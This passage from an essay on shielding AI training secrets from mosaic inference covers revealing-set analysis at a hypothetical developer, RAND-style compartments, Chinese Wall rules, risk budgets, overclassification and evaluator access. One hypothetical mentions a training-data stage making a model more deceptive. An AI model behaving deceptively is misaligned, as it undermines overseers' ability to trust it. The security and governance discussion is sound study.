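With four items, the team can check all 16 possible groups by hand. The number of groups doubles with each extra item, and no known method finds the exact answer quickly in every large case. A simple approximation is to keep choosing the item that covers the most uncovered sets per unit of cost. After the correction for B, E covers two sets for 3, C covers two for 4, and A covers one for 5. The team therefore picks E, then C, which covers the remaining set {A, C} at a lower cost than A. The approximation gives the exact answer here, but it doesn't always.

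The method also shows when protecting a few items won't be enough. If any k of n similar items together reveal a secret, an organisation has to protect n − k + 1 of them to prevent anyone from collecting k. If any ten of the Atomic Energy Commission's twelve monthly shipping records were enough to estimate the yearly total, the Commission would have to protect three. If 475 of the 500 silo locations counted as a complete list, the government would have to protect 26. But if any two of 100 reports revealed something important, officials would have to protect 99.

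The keystone rule adds few restrictions when a secret takes many items to reveal or when several revealing sets share an item, but it adds many when many different pairs can reveal the secret. Quist's example of the two reports has only one pair, so raising either report to Secret would solve the problem. The sensible choice is the report fewer people need.

### What can make the answer wrong

The calculation works only if the list of revealing sets is complete. Dunmore's team listed the combinations that reveal the parameter count, but suppose it forgot that the total amount of computation is also a secret. A gives the number of chips and days, and a rival can guess the utilisation, so A is nearly enough by itself to reveal that total, even if C and E are protected. With the missing secret on the list, the least burdensome choice would be to restrict A and E, for a total burden of 8, and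 C could stay internal. The omission would therefore have led the team to restrict C instead of A.

Nobody can check every combination of a real company's files, so a team has to start with the facts it most wants to hide and ask experienced engineers how they would work out each one.

A rival may also have some of the pieces already. The team correctly treated D and F as known, but it can't be sure about C, the slide everyone saw at the all-staff talk. If a former employee remembers 24 trillion tokens and tells a new employer, {A, C} becomes {A}. Restricting the slide is then useless against that employer, and the right assets to restrict are again A and E.

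A company therefore has to consider what it has published and also what people may have leaked or remembered, which it can't know exactly. It can repeat the calculation for several possible rivals and look for a set of protected assets that stops them all. Protecting A and E costs only 1 more than protecting C and E, and it stops both a rival who knows only public facts and a rival who knows the token count. If Dunmore has serious doubts about who remembers the slide, the extra cost seems worth paying.

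Even this answer fails if the rival can also estimate the number of chips from a building permit and guess how long the run took. The set then contains no protected item, so Dunmore should stop spending money to hide what the set reveals at that level of precision.

Later disclosures can have the same effect. Suppose a Dunmore researcher mentions at a conference that the company trains its flagship on 50 tokens per parameter. The ratio alone doesn't give the size of the model, but anyone who knows that the token count is 24 trillion can divide it by 50 and get 480 billion parameters.

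The job log now gives the answer without the slide. If there are 50 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens is 50N, and the formula from earlier becomes

total operations ≈ 6 × N × 50N = 300N²

The log and a typical utilisation of 40 per cent give 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Dividing by 300 and taking the square root again gives about 480 billion parameters. A and C each reveal the parameter count when combined with the public remark, so Dunmore has to protect A, C and E, which raises the total cost from 7 to 12.

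Dunmore should therefore rerun the calculation before each talk, paper or job posting. It can then compare the value of the remark with the extra cost of 5, and may decide to leave the remark out. A yearly review like the Army's would find the problem months after the talk.

Extra copies of a fact can also change which set of assets costs least to protect. Suppose the token count appears on a wiki page as well as the slide, and restricting the page costs 2. Protecting the slide, the page and E then costs 9, so protecting A and E now costs less, at 8. The team has to treat C as a fact, find every place where it appears, and add up the cost of restricting them all.

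Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a developer can rely on protecting "just a few crown jewels", because the most valuable insights are often easy to share. They center their framework on compartments, so that fewer people know an insight in full and fewer devices hold it. If they are right, raising the labels on C and E won't help unless Dunmore also limits how many of the remaining pieces one person can collect.

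## Controlling who can collect the pieces

Dunmore could leave its fragments at their present tiers and limit how many any one person can gather. Engineers could still read the job log without asking permission, but they wouldn't also have the slide with the token count. Dunmore could limit what a piece of software, a supplier or the readers of its published papers can gather in the same way.

The usual way to do this inside an organisation is with compartments, as in the framework that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026.

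### How RAND made its framework

RAND consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten took part remotely in their own time. The experts judged how feasible each method of stealing an insight would be for attackers at five levels of capability, and how well a defender could counter it. The researchers compared the two sets of scores to find levels where the proposed defences were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

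Of the 44 attack methods on the final list, 38 came from RAND's earlier study of model weights. Most of the six new ones reflect how easily a person can see, remember or repeat an insight. In one of them, elicitation, somebody draws technical details out of a researcher in what seems to be an ordinary conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list eight panel participants under security engineering or security leadership, three under human intelligence attacks, and only one under AI research. That mix is reasonable for ranking threats but less suitable for judging how much a compartment would slow down a research team.

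### One question at five levels

The framework's main example returns to Dr Chen, the data researcher whose colleague pasted a whole training recipe into Slack. She has to decide what data her team should work on next, so she wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. RAND shows how she would get her answer at each insight security level.

ISL1 has no compartments. The company encrypts and logs its messages and makes employees sign in securely, but anyone who has signed in can open any team's files. Chen opens the recipe team's repository and reads everything. A thief who takes over any employee's account can do the same.

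At ISL2, the repository is closed to other teams. Chen asks her manager, who asks the leader of the recipe team. The leader sends Chen a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, which is all she needs. Only managers' judgement and the company's habits keep the full recipe from being passed along.

At ISL3, the arrangement becomes formal. The recipe belongs to a compartment called ALPINE, and Chen's team works in another called SUMMIT. Each compartment has a written list of members, which the company's login system enforces, and the members sign confidentiality agreements that mention the codeword. A researcher cleared for ALPINE sends Chen a sanitised summary through a logged channel. It describes the effect of the data but leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings. The monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

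At ISL4, two members of ALPINE must approve the transfer. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder with full control of SUMMIT's servers still can't decrypt ALPINE's files. Chen's copy carries a hidden marker that identifies her as the recipient. The operating system tracks any document she bases on the summary and stops her from exporting it to an unapproved location.

By ISL5 the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, and nobody belongs to both. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request through administrators who aren't cleared for its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it across on removable media under a two-person rule.

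Chen receives a summary at ISL2 and every higher level, but the higher levels make it harder for an attacker to get anything more. Even at ISL5, an attacker who compromised all of SUMMIT's systems could learn something about ALPINE from the summary, which is on those systems. RAND's claim that the attacker would learn nothing about ALPINE is therefore slightly too strong.

Summaries that are harmless individually may reveal the recipe when combined. Suppose Chen asks in March about the share of code in the data, in May about the share of mathematics and in July about the order of the data. SUMMIT then holds three summaries, possibly from three different writers, each of whom checked only that their own didn't reveal the recipe. Sanitising one answer at a time has the same weakness as labelling one file at a time, so whoever writes the third summary needs to see the first two.

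### Splitting a revealing set

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each developer to decide where to draw compartment boundaries. Their examples include boundaries between new architectures and data processing, and between research prototypes and production systems. These boundaries follow the way teams already work, so a single compartment may contain all the assets that together reveal a training method.

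At Dunmore, different teams happen to need the two items in {A, C}, the job log and the slide. The engineers who run the cluster need the log and the data team needs the token count, so a boundary between the teams also splits the set. No boundary can split {E, F} because F is public, so Dunmore still has to protect E as a keystone item.

Several of RAND's other controls help to keep the pieces apart.

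**Codewords.** A codeword such as ALPINE doesn't reveal what the compartment contains, so employees can use it in tickets and messages, as in "Please give her ALPINE access." However, a codeword links everything that carries it, as "Juniper" did at Dunmore. Someone who searched the ticket system for ALPINE might be able to count the compartment's members and see when the team grew.

**Assembly at run time.** RAND suggests that software bring sensitive components together only when a job needs them, then delete the result or restrict access to it. Dunmore could keep the data schedule in one compartment and the optimiser settings in another, and have the cluster combine them when a training run starts, so that no engineer would need a complete configuration file. This protection fails if the training program prints all its settings at the top of the log, where every engineer who investigates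 a crash will read them.

**Alerts.** At ISL3, the company records whenever someone reads or copies material across a compartment boundary. RAND says repeated copying from several compartments to one destination should trigger a review. This addresses the mosaic effect much more directly than a rule about single files, since each copy might be permitted on its own. But a manager who writes a weekly progress report also copies from several compartments into one place, and an employee who memorises one number a month may never trigger an alert.

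**Hidden markers.** The marker in Chen's copy, or a "canary" version of a recipe with slightly altered settings, can show who leaked a document. Both work less well against someone who leaks a conclusion. An employee who combines A and C and tells a rival "about 480 billion parameters" hands over no marked text, and rounding would hide small alterations to the figures.

All of these controls also have to cover the company's AI assistants, because an assistant that can search every compartment can combine pieces that its users cannot.

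### What the experts disagreed about

RAND's experts agreed that protecting insights requires compartments, but disagreed about some of the more expensive measures. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded facilities were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against foreign governments.

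Measures that would slow down research were even more controversial. People who stressed security and people who stressed the drawbacks of these measures generally agreed that security was needed and that the drawbacks would be large. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the drawbacks at a particular company.

The exercise couldn't have settled that question, because the experts rated attacks and countermeasures but not how much research time the countermeasures would take. RAND expects the constraints to become noticeable at ISL3 and to reshape the whole organisation at ISL4 and ISL5. That seems right, but a developer would need to know whether ISL3 would take one hour a week from its researchers or ten.

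### Access that depends on what someone has already read

A compartment list is fixed in advance, and a member who has read nothing has the same access as one who has read everything. The alternative is to decide each request based on what the person has already read.

Brewer and Nash (1989) modeled such a rule mathematically in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. The rule came from finance, where an analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitor. In the model, all the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. The computer keeps a table of who has opened what. It grants a request only if the file is in a dataset the person has already opened, or in a conflict class where the person hasn't opened anything.

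Suppose a firm holds data on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst can open any of the files first. If she opens Oil Company A's, she can still open Bank A's, because banks and oil companies are in different classes, but she can no longer open Oil Company B's. If she had opened Oil Company B's first, she would have lost access to Oil Company A's instead. The two oil companies' files are equally sensitive, and no label on either could produce this result, because her access depends on which one she opened first.

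Dunmore could treat the job log and the slide as two competing companies. An engineer who had opened the log could not then open the slide, and vice versa. The original rule would be too strict for a set of three items. If nobody could guess the utilisation figure, it would take A, B and C together to reveal the exact parameter count, but the rule would let each person see only one. Dunmore could instead let each person see any two and refuse the third.

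Brewer and Nash prove that under this rule, if a class contains five companies, a firm needs at least five analysts to cover them all. It may need more, because analysts choose their companies freely. If all five choose Oil Company A, none of them can open Oil Company B's files.

Information can also pass through a colleague. If one analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, a second analyst who works on Bank A and Oil Company B can read them there. To prevent this, the model forbids anyone to write to one company's files while able to read another's, unless the other's data have been sanitised. Applied strictly, this rule stops an analyst with two clients from writing to either client's files. A research laboratory could hardly work that way. It could apply the rule to each computer session instead of each person, but neither version prevents colleagues from sharing information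 in conversation.

The table of past access also covers only what people opened on the computer, so it misses the talk where Dunmore showed the slide to its whole staff. Everyone who attended could therefore open the job log while already knowing the token count. Adding the talk to the table would bar them all from the log, including the engineers who need it every day.

The rule may suit suppliers better than employees, because suppliers' situation is closer to the rule's original setting. A firm that writes training examples for four competing developers could assign each worker to one client and deny them access to the other three clients' instructions. The firm's managers could still compare all four, but a stolen worker account would expose only one client.

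### Budgets for exposure

The Chinese Wall rule works only for combinations that somebody has identified, so a developer might want to limit how much each person can learn, whatever the combination. Researchers have worked out such a limit for statistics about people.

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain illness. The count rises from 416 one day to 417 the next, and an employer knows that only one person was added to the data in between. The employer now knows that this person is ill, though neither count named anyone. *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, which uses a count of 416 to discuss such attacks, warns that plausible assumptions about the adversary make it easy to argue that one piece of information is harmless. It proposes adding a little random noise to every answer.

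Differential privacy is a precise version of this remedy. The publisher adds enough noise that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and better protection. Under the simplest rule for combining answers, called basic composition, the costs add up:

total privacy cost ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

The publisher can therefore set a budget for total privacy loss. In course material from OpenDP, an open-source project on differential privacy, a program subtracts the privacy loss of each answer from the budget and refuses any query whose loss would exceed what is left. With a budget of 1, it could give answers with losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, but would have to refuse a fourth with a loss of 0.2. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing up money, because making one answer more accurate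 leaves less of the budget for the others.

Others have proposed risk budgets for people who read secret documents. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, suggested requiring tokens for access. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), a paper from IBM and the US Department of Defense, proposes giving each user "a line of risk credit". The system estimates each request's risk by multiplying the probability of damage by its size. It grants low-risk requests without using any credit, refuses very risky ones, and grants those in between in exchange for some of the user's credit.

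That design would do little against a mosaic, because someone collecting fragments makes many low-risk requests. Suppose requests are free up to a risk of 2 units. A request rated 5 uses 3 units of credit, but a thousand requests rated 1 use none. JASON's scheme handles this better because it charges for every access, but Cheng and colleagues point out that it has no uniform way to value a token. They leave the choice of unit in their own system to the policy writer.

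Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, suggested that employees buy and sell tokens in an internal market. They argue that limiting the number of tokens limits the total damage an organisation can suffer, even if the risk estimates are inaccurate, which ordinary access controls don't attempt. The limit on tokens does hold, but it does little to limit damage if the tokens are wrongly priced. In simulations, they found that the market balanced risk and benefit better than fixed allocations did, but they assumed that an organisation can estimate both reasonably well.

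Research documents have no sound unit for measuring how much each one reveals. In differential privacy, the publisher knows the privacy loss from an answer because the publisher chose how much noise to add, and the guarantee holds whatever the reader already knows. An engineer who opens a job log sees the exact chip count with no noise added, so the formula gives an infinite privacy loss and any budget would forbid opening the log. The losses from separate files can't simply be added up either, because facts can reveal more together than they do separately, or can repeat each other.

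Suppose Dunmore counts each internal document as one point and allows 30 points a month. An engineer who reads 30 error reports while investigating a crash has used up the allowance and learned nothing that a rival would want. A colleague who opens A and C uses two points and can work out the size of the flagship model. Dunmore could assign 16 points each to A and C, so that nobody could open both in the same month. But it would have to know that the two documents are revealing together, and in that case the Chinese Wall rule blocks the pair without using up anyone's allowance for other work.

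A monthly allowance also lets a patient insider open A in June and C in July, but without the monthly reset, every engineer would eventually be locked out. Two employees can also get around the allowance by pooling what they have read. OpenDP's program avoids this by counting all the analysts' use against a single budget, but one shared by a whole company would run out within hours.

A crude count of how much each employee reads is still useful for deciding when to ask questions. RAND's ISL3 includes software that establishes how much each employee normally reads and flags sharp increases. Somebody should ask an employee who suddenly opens ten times as many files as usual for an explanation, though there may be a good one.

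### Reviewing what the company publishes

Dunmore can't track what each outsider has read, so it has to assume that a rival has read everything. The budget then becomes a list of what is already public, and reviewers check every new paper, talk or job posting against it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reviews of papers, blog posts and social media profiles at ISL4. That seems late for a measure that takes so little effort, particularly since a rival can read a job posting without attacking anything. OpenAI's job postings for its device show why reviewers need the list. Anyone who hadn't seen the first two would have taken the third for an ordinary opening for an operating systems engineer.

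It works best as a list of facts instead of documents, with a note of how precisely outsiders know each one. Dunmore's might begin like this:

| What outsiders can know | How they know it | How precisely |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips at Dunmore's site | Building permit for 28 megawatts | At most about 20,000 |
| Size of the flagship model | Tests of its factual knowledge | Within a factor of about three |
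| Dunmore orders its training data in stages | Job posting (D) | Not the number of stages, or which model |
| Dunmore's researchers invented an optimiser | Published abstract (F) | In detail, but only for small models |

Suppose an engineer wants to mention, in a talk about hardware failures, that the flagship's training run lasted 100 days. A reviewer with only the slides would probably approve this, but one who also had the list would notice the building permit. Assuming a typical utilisation of 40 per cent, the run length and the permit together imply a total of up to 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Outsiders could already have guessed the length of the run, but the talk would give them the actual figure. The engineer can leave it out and report failures per thousand chips per day instead.

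Vague figures need the same check. If one speaker says the flagship's training data exceeded 20 trillion tokens and another tells a journalist it was under 25 trillion, together they have revealed nearly as much as the slide. A fact stays on the list even after Dunmore takes down the job posting that revealed it, because somebody may have saved a copy.

The list belongs in a high tier because it would be very useful to a rival if it also noted which missing fact would complete each picture. Reviewers' access is harder to limit, because they can't tell what a talk would reveal about ALPINE and SUMMIT together unless they know what is in both. A company that keeps its secrets separate therefore has to let its reviewers see them together.

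### When a researcher needs several pieces

A researcher working on a good idea may need the same pieces of information as a thief. At ISL5, no one is allowed to belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult because AI researchers often have to integrate insights from several fields.

A sanitised summary helps only someone who knows what to ask. Suppose two changes help only when combined, like the pairs that Claude Fable 5 found in the speedrun. If one were in ALPINE and the other in SUMMIT, each team would test its own change, see training get worse and drop it, with no reason to send the other team a question.

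Intelligence agencies have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues observe that nobody can write the access rules in advance, because the information analysts need to pool depends on events. When the rules are too rigid, people make exceptions that nobody counts, and some organisations develop a culture in which it is better to ask for forgiveness than permission. A researcher at Dunmore who waited a week for a sanitised summary might well message a friend on the other team next time, and the friend might send the whole recipe.

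Dunmore could instead give a few senior researchers access to every compartment so that somebody can connect the work across them, but those are the people a rival would most like to hire.

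## Keeping combination rules from restricting almost everything

A company that considers how assets combine can easily restrict too much. If Dunmore's reviewers ask whether an item could help reveal a training method when combined with others, they will nearly always have to answer yes, and engineers will lose access to files that no rival would bother to steal.

### Why almost any item qualifies

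Any document whose contents a reader can't predict could reveal a secret when combined with some imaginable second item, so reviewers have to ask how likely the combination is and how much harm it would do. Suppose an informant in Dunmore's canteen has agreed to serve fish on Tuesday only if the flagship uses Juniper. A menu listing fish that day, together with the agreement, would reveal that the flagship uses Juniper, though neither would do so alone. A more realistic example is Dunmore's catering invoices, which could help a rival date a large training run because orders for late-night meals probably rise when one begins.

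The reviewer also cannot settle the matter by checking every combination. A collection of n documents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 10,000 documents contain about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. At a minute per pair, one person would need over 400 working years to check the pairs alone. One more document would add 10,000 pairs and about 50 million triples.

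A language model would be much cheaper. If every document were one page of 700 tokens, a model priced at $1 per million tokens could read all the pairs for about $70,000, though the triples would cost around $350 million. But if the model wrongly flagged one harmless pair in a thousand, it would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Each document belongs to 9,999 pairs, so the average document would appear in about ten false alarms. If the errors fell at random and Dunmore restricted both documents in every flagged pair, it could expect fewer than one of its 10,000 documents to remain unrestricted. Restricting only one document from each pair would still close off more than half the collection.

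Starting from the secrets, as the hitting-set method does, and reviewing documents by class takes far less work. Suppose Dunmore has 12 facts it wants to hide and sorts its files into 20 classes, such as job logs, all-staff slides and catering invoices. For each of the 240 pairs of fact and class, the team decides whether documents in that class could realistically help reveal that fact. At ten minutes per pair, this takes one person 40 hours. Most answers will be no, and the team can then examine individual files, and combinations of them, in the classes with at least one yes.

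This method will miss the occasional file that differs from the rest of its class, such as a chat message in a social channel that mentions the learning rate. Like the hitting-set method, it also misses any secret that nobody put on the list. These losses matter, but exhaustive review isn't an option.

### Overclassification in government

Governments have found over decades that reviewers tend to classify too much. In 2010 the US Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act to stop agencies from classifying information unnecessarily or at too high a level. Congress hoped that agencies would then share more with each other, with state and local governments and with private companies. The act also required inspectors general to check whether their agencies followed the classification rules.

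The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, a briefing written for Congress two months later, reports the Information Security Oversight Office's estimates that agencies spent $8.8 billion on the classification system in the 2009 financial year and that $44.7 million of this, or 0.5 per cent, went on declassification. The government also had a backlog of more than 400 million pages of classified records that were at least 25 years old.

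These figures are rough because the agencies supplied their own unaudited estimates, and the total leaves out the CIA, the National Security Agency and four other intelligence bodies. The total also covers guards, background checks and secure computers, which any secrecy system needs, so it can't show how much of the material should have been open.

Statements by senior officials are better evidence of that, because these officials have strong reasons to defend the system. In January 2022 Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote to two senators that deficiencies in the classification system were undermining national security by making it harder to share information in time. Neither her letter nor the cost figures covered compilations separately from ordinary secrets. Still, rules about combinations leave even more to reviewers' judgement, and reviewers' incentives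 all favour restriction, because a reviewer may be investigated for releasing the last piece of a mosaic but will probably never hear about restricting a harmless log.

Needless restrictions also make a system less credible, as Quist warned in *Classification of Compilations of Information*. An engineer at Dunmore who found a "highly restricted" label on a slide that the whole company had already seen would take the same label less seriously on the training code. Linwei Ding's lawyers made a similar point about Google's labels in his defence.

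### Slower research and fewer safety papers

Restrictions can also erode the lead they are supposed to protect. If the new rules slow Dunmore's research by 10 per cent while its rivals carry on as before, Dunmore loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If its secrets give it a lead of about two and a half months, the low estimate in the dispute over their value, that lead would be gone in about two years. A ten-month lead would last more than eight years. The 10 per cent is a guess, because nobody has measured the slowdown at a real developer, but a company could measure it by recording how long staff wait for access.

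Combination rules can block safety research because much of it is about training. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data to make a model safer, and readers can't judge such a method without knowing how the model was trained. If Dunmore's safety team found that the third stage of its data curriculum made the flagship more deceptive, other developers would benefit from a warning. But a useful warning would describe the third stage, so a reviewer with a list of revealing sets would have good grounds to stop the paper, and outsiders would never learn that it had existed.

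A partial remedy is to put the sensitive details in a separate addendum so that the rest of a document can circulate. Under Obama's Executive Order 13526, officials should do this whenever practicable if only a small part of a document is classified. Dunmore could publish the finding that late changes in the data mixture can increase deception, and keep its own settings in an annex for outside evaluators. Other developers would get the warning but would have to work out for themselves whether their own mixtures were at risk.

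### What evaluators can see and publish

To judge whether a developer's models are dangerous, an outside evaluator may need to combine training details, internal tests and evidence of how staff use the models, which a combination rule tries to keep apart. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that evaluators should have the same access as employees. It says that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development, and reveal little about the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work, but its argument about timing is sound.

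Developers began granting such access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. The evaluators therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

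OpenAI made a similar arrangement in November with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's heavily redacted assessment of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research was an early test of these terms. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is more than people who request records from a government agency usually learn, but they still can't check the reasoning.

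A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the missing material on 27 November. Anthropic refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to the committee's chair, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". The chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne pointed out that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

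Byrne's distinction is the right one for a tier scheme, which exists to let some people read what others can't. If Anthropic objected that each new reader adds a risk of leaks, it would have to explain why a few members of parliament pose more of a risk than the many employees who already have access.

Earlier reviews had lost much less to redaction. The redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, did not matter to its conclusions except where noted. Anthropic could veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but redacted nothing. Those reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. The November team had much deeper access and was studying the pace of research itself, so its best evidence was the kind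 that competitors want. Combination rules will probably interfere most with evaluations like this, regardless of the contract's veto terms.

Some of the information withheld from the public doesn't look like a training secret. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two seemed plausible. A competitor would learn no technique from this franker wording, but the difference mattered because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning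 threshold.

Employees who talk to evaluators also need to know what they may say. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

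Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, a combination rule would make such disputes more common. An employee can check the label on a document before discussing it, but can't easily check what the listener already knows. A cautious employee would say as little as possible to evaluators, withholding even things the company would have been happy to share.

### Six possible limits

A developer could require every restriction based on a combination of assets to pass a further test. Six candidates follow, most of them adapted from the US classification rules. Each would remove many needless restrictions but would sometimes release something that deserved protection.

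**Name the added fact.** As under section 1.7(e), the reviewer has to say what the combination reveals, here by writing it down in one sentence. (The sentence itself may need a high tier. The executive order requires a reason on each classified document, but lets officials leave it out if it would reveal more classified information.)

This test fails when a rival can find something in the files that their owner hasn't noticed. Suppose a year of Dunmore's experiment logs shows that two settings, each harmful alone, appear together in all the best runs. Nobody at Dunmore has spotted the pattern, so no reviewer can name it, and Dunmore shares the logs with a supplier. A rival then obtains the logs, and its AI model finds the pattern in an afternoon. A company could reduce this risk by analyzing a large set of records itself before sharing it, although it might still miss what a better model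 would find.

A combination rule should restrict an item only if the reviewer can name someone who could realistically get the other pieces. A reviewer at Dunmore might point to a rival that has hired a former employee who remembers the token count. If the remaining pieces are in two closed compartments and nobody can describe a realistic way to reach both, the item stays open.

The difficulty is that a successful theft can go unnoticed. Google discovered Ding's year of uploads only months after they had ended. If a Google reviewer in the summer of 2023 had needed to name someone outside the company who had the chip specifications, the reviewer could not have done so, and would have released any document that was dangerous only in combination with them. A safer rule would ask for a type of attacker instead of a name, and RAND's levels would provide suitable types. The reviewer could then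 say that an organised criminal group or a disloyal employee could plausibly get the other pieces, without knowing whether one already had.

**Combination rules should exclude what is already public.** Dunmore's own job posting clearly counts as public, but a fact shouldn't count just because somebody has stated it online. Suppose anonymous posts put the flagship at 200, 480 and 900 billion parameters, and one of them is right. A reviewer might decide that the parameter count is now public and that the slide with the token count no longer needs protection. Yet a rival with the job log could use the slide to work out which post was right. Under the executive order, an unauthorised disclosure doesn't automatically declassify the same information held by the government. Dunmore could likewise treat a fact as public only if the company has confirmed it or outsiders can verify it.

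**Doubtful cases should get the lower level.** The executive order bars officials from classifying information when there is significant doubt about whether it needs classification. When they doubt which level it needs, they must choose the lower one. The first rule creates no rights that a court can enforce, so it relies on officials to restrain themselves.

For a company, the trouble with this test is that it considers how sure the reviewer is and ignores how much is at stake. Let p be the chance that a combination reveals a secret, H the harm if it does, and c the cost of restricting an item to prevent this. The restriction is worth having when

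p × H > c

Suppose a draft paper has a 20 per cent chance of giving away an idea as valuable as the one behind o1. If H is 100 and c is 5, the expected harm from releasing it is 20, four times the loss from restricting it. But a reviewer who is only 20 per cent sure has significant doubt and would release the draft. Dunmore can lift a restriction next month but cannot undo a release. The lower level is a good default for routine settings, where H is small, but a bad one for an unusual idea that a few words could reveal.

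**Each rule can have an expiry date.** US officials who classify something must choose a date or event that will end the classification. If they can't settle on an earlier date or event, the executive order on classification sets a default of ten years, which they can extend to 25. The order makes exceptions for the identities of human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. AI training methods go out of date much faster than that, so Dunmore might choose six months, or the release of its next flagship model.

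But an old fact can become part of a new mosaic. Suppose the restrictions on the job log and the slide expire when the next model comes out. Anyone can now calculate that the old flagship had 480 billion parameters and 24 trillion tokens, a ratio of 50 tokens per parameter. If Dunmore kept that ratio and used four times as much computation for the new model, a rival who can estimate the computation from a building permit only has to divide it by 300 and take the square root:

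√(2.8 × 10²⁶ / 300) ≈ 960 billion parameters

The old files reveal the size of the new model. The label should therefore expire when Dunmore stops using the ratio, not when it retires the model.

**Appeals.** Under the executive order, people with authorised access should challenge classifications they believe are improper. Agencies must protect challengers from retribution and offer a review by an impartial official or panel, and challengers can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. A company could copy nearly all of this. A safety researcher who wanted to show a restricted log to METR could ask for a ruling first, which would protect them later.

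Appeals can disclose protected information when panels judge each one separately. Suppose the cluster engineers appeal against the label on the job log, showing that the log identifies no model and that they need it every day, and they win. A month later, the data team asks a different panel to release the slide, which gives only a token count, and also wins. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they disclose the parameter count. A panel therefore needs to see the revealing sets and past decisions, even if it can't explain a refusal to the person who appealed.

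Dunmore shouldn't let every one of the six tests overrule a restriction on its own. If each test wrongly released 5 per cent of the combinations that deserve protection, and their errors were independent, the six together would release 26 per cent. Two of the tests, naming the added fact and excluding what is public, are easy to apply and catch the claims with the least substance, so either one could be enough to release an item. With the same error rate, those two would wrongly release about 10 per cent. The type of attacker and the degree of doubt could then help to decide how high the tier should be, and the expiry date and the appeal would let Dunmore correct the label later.
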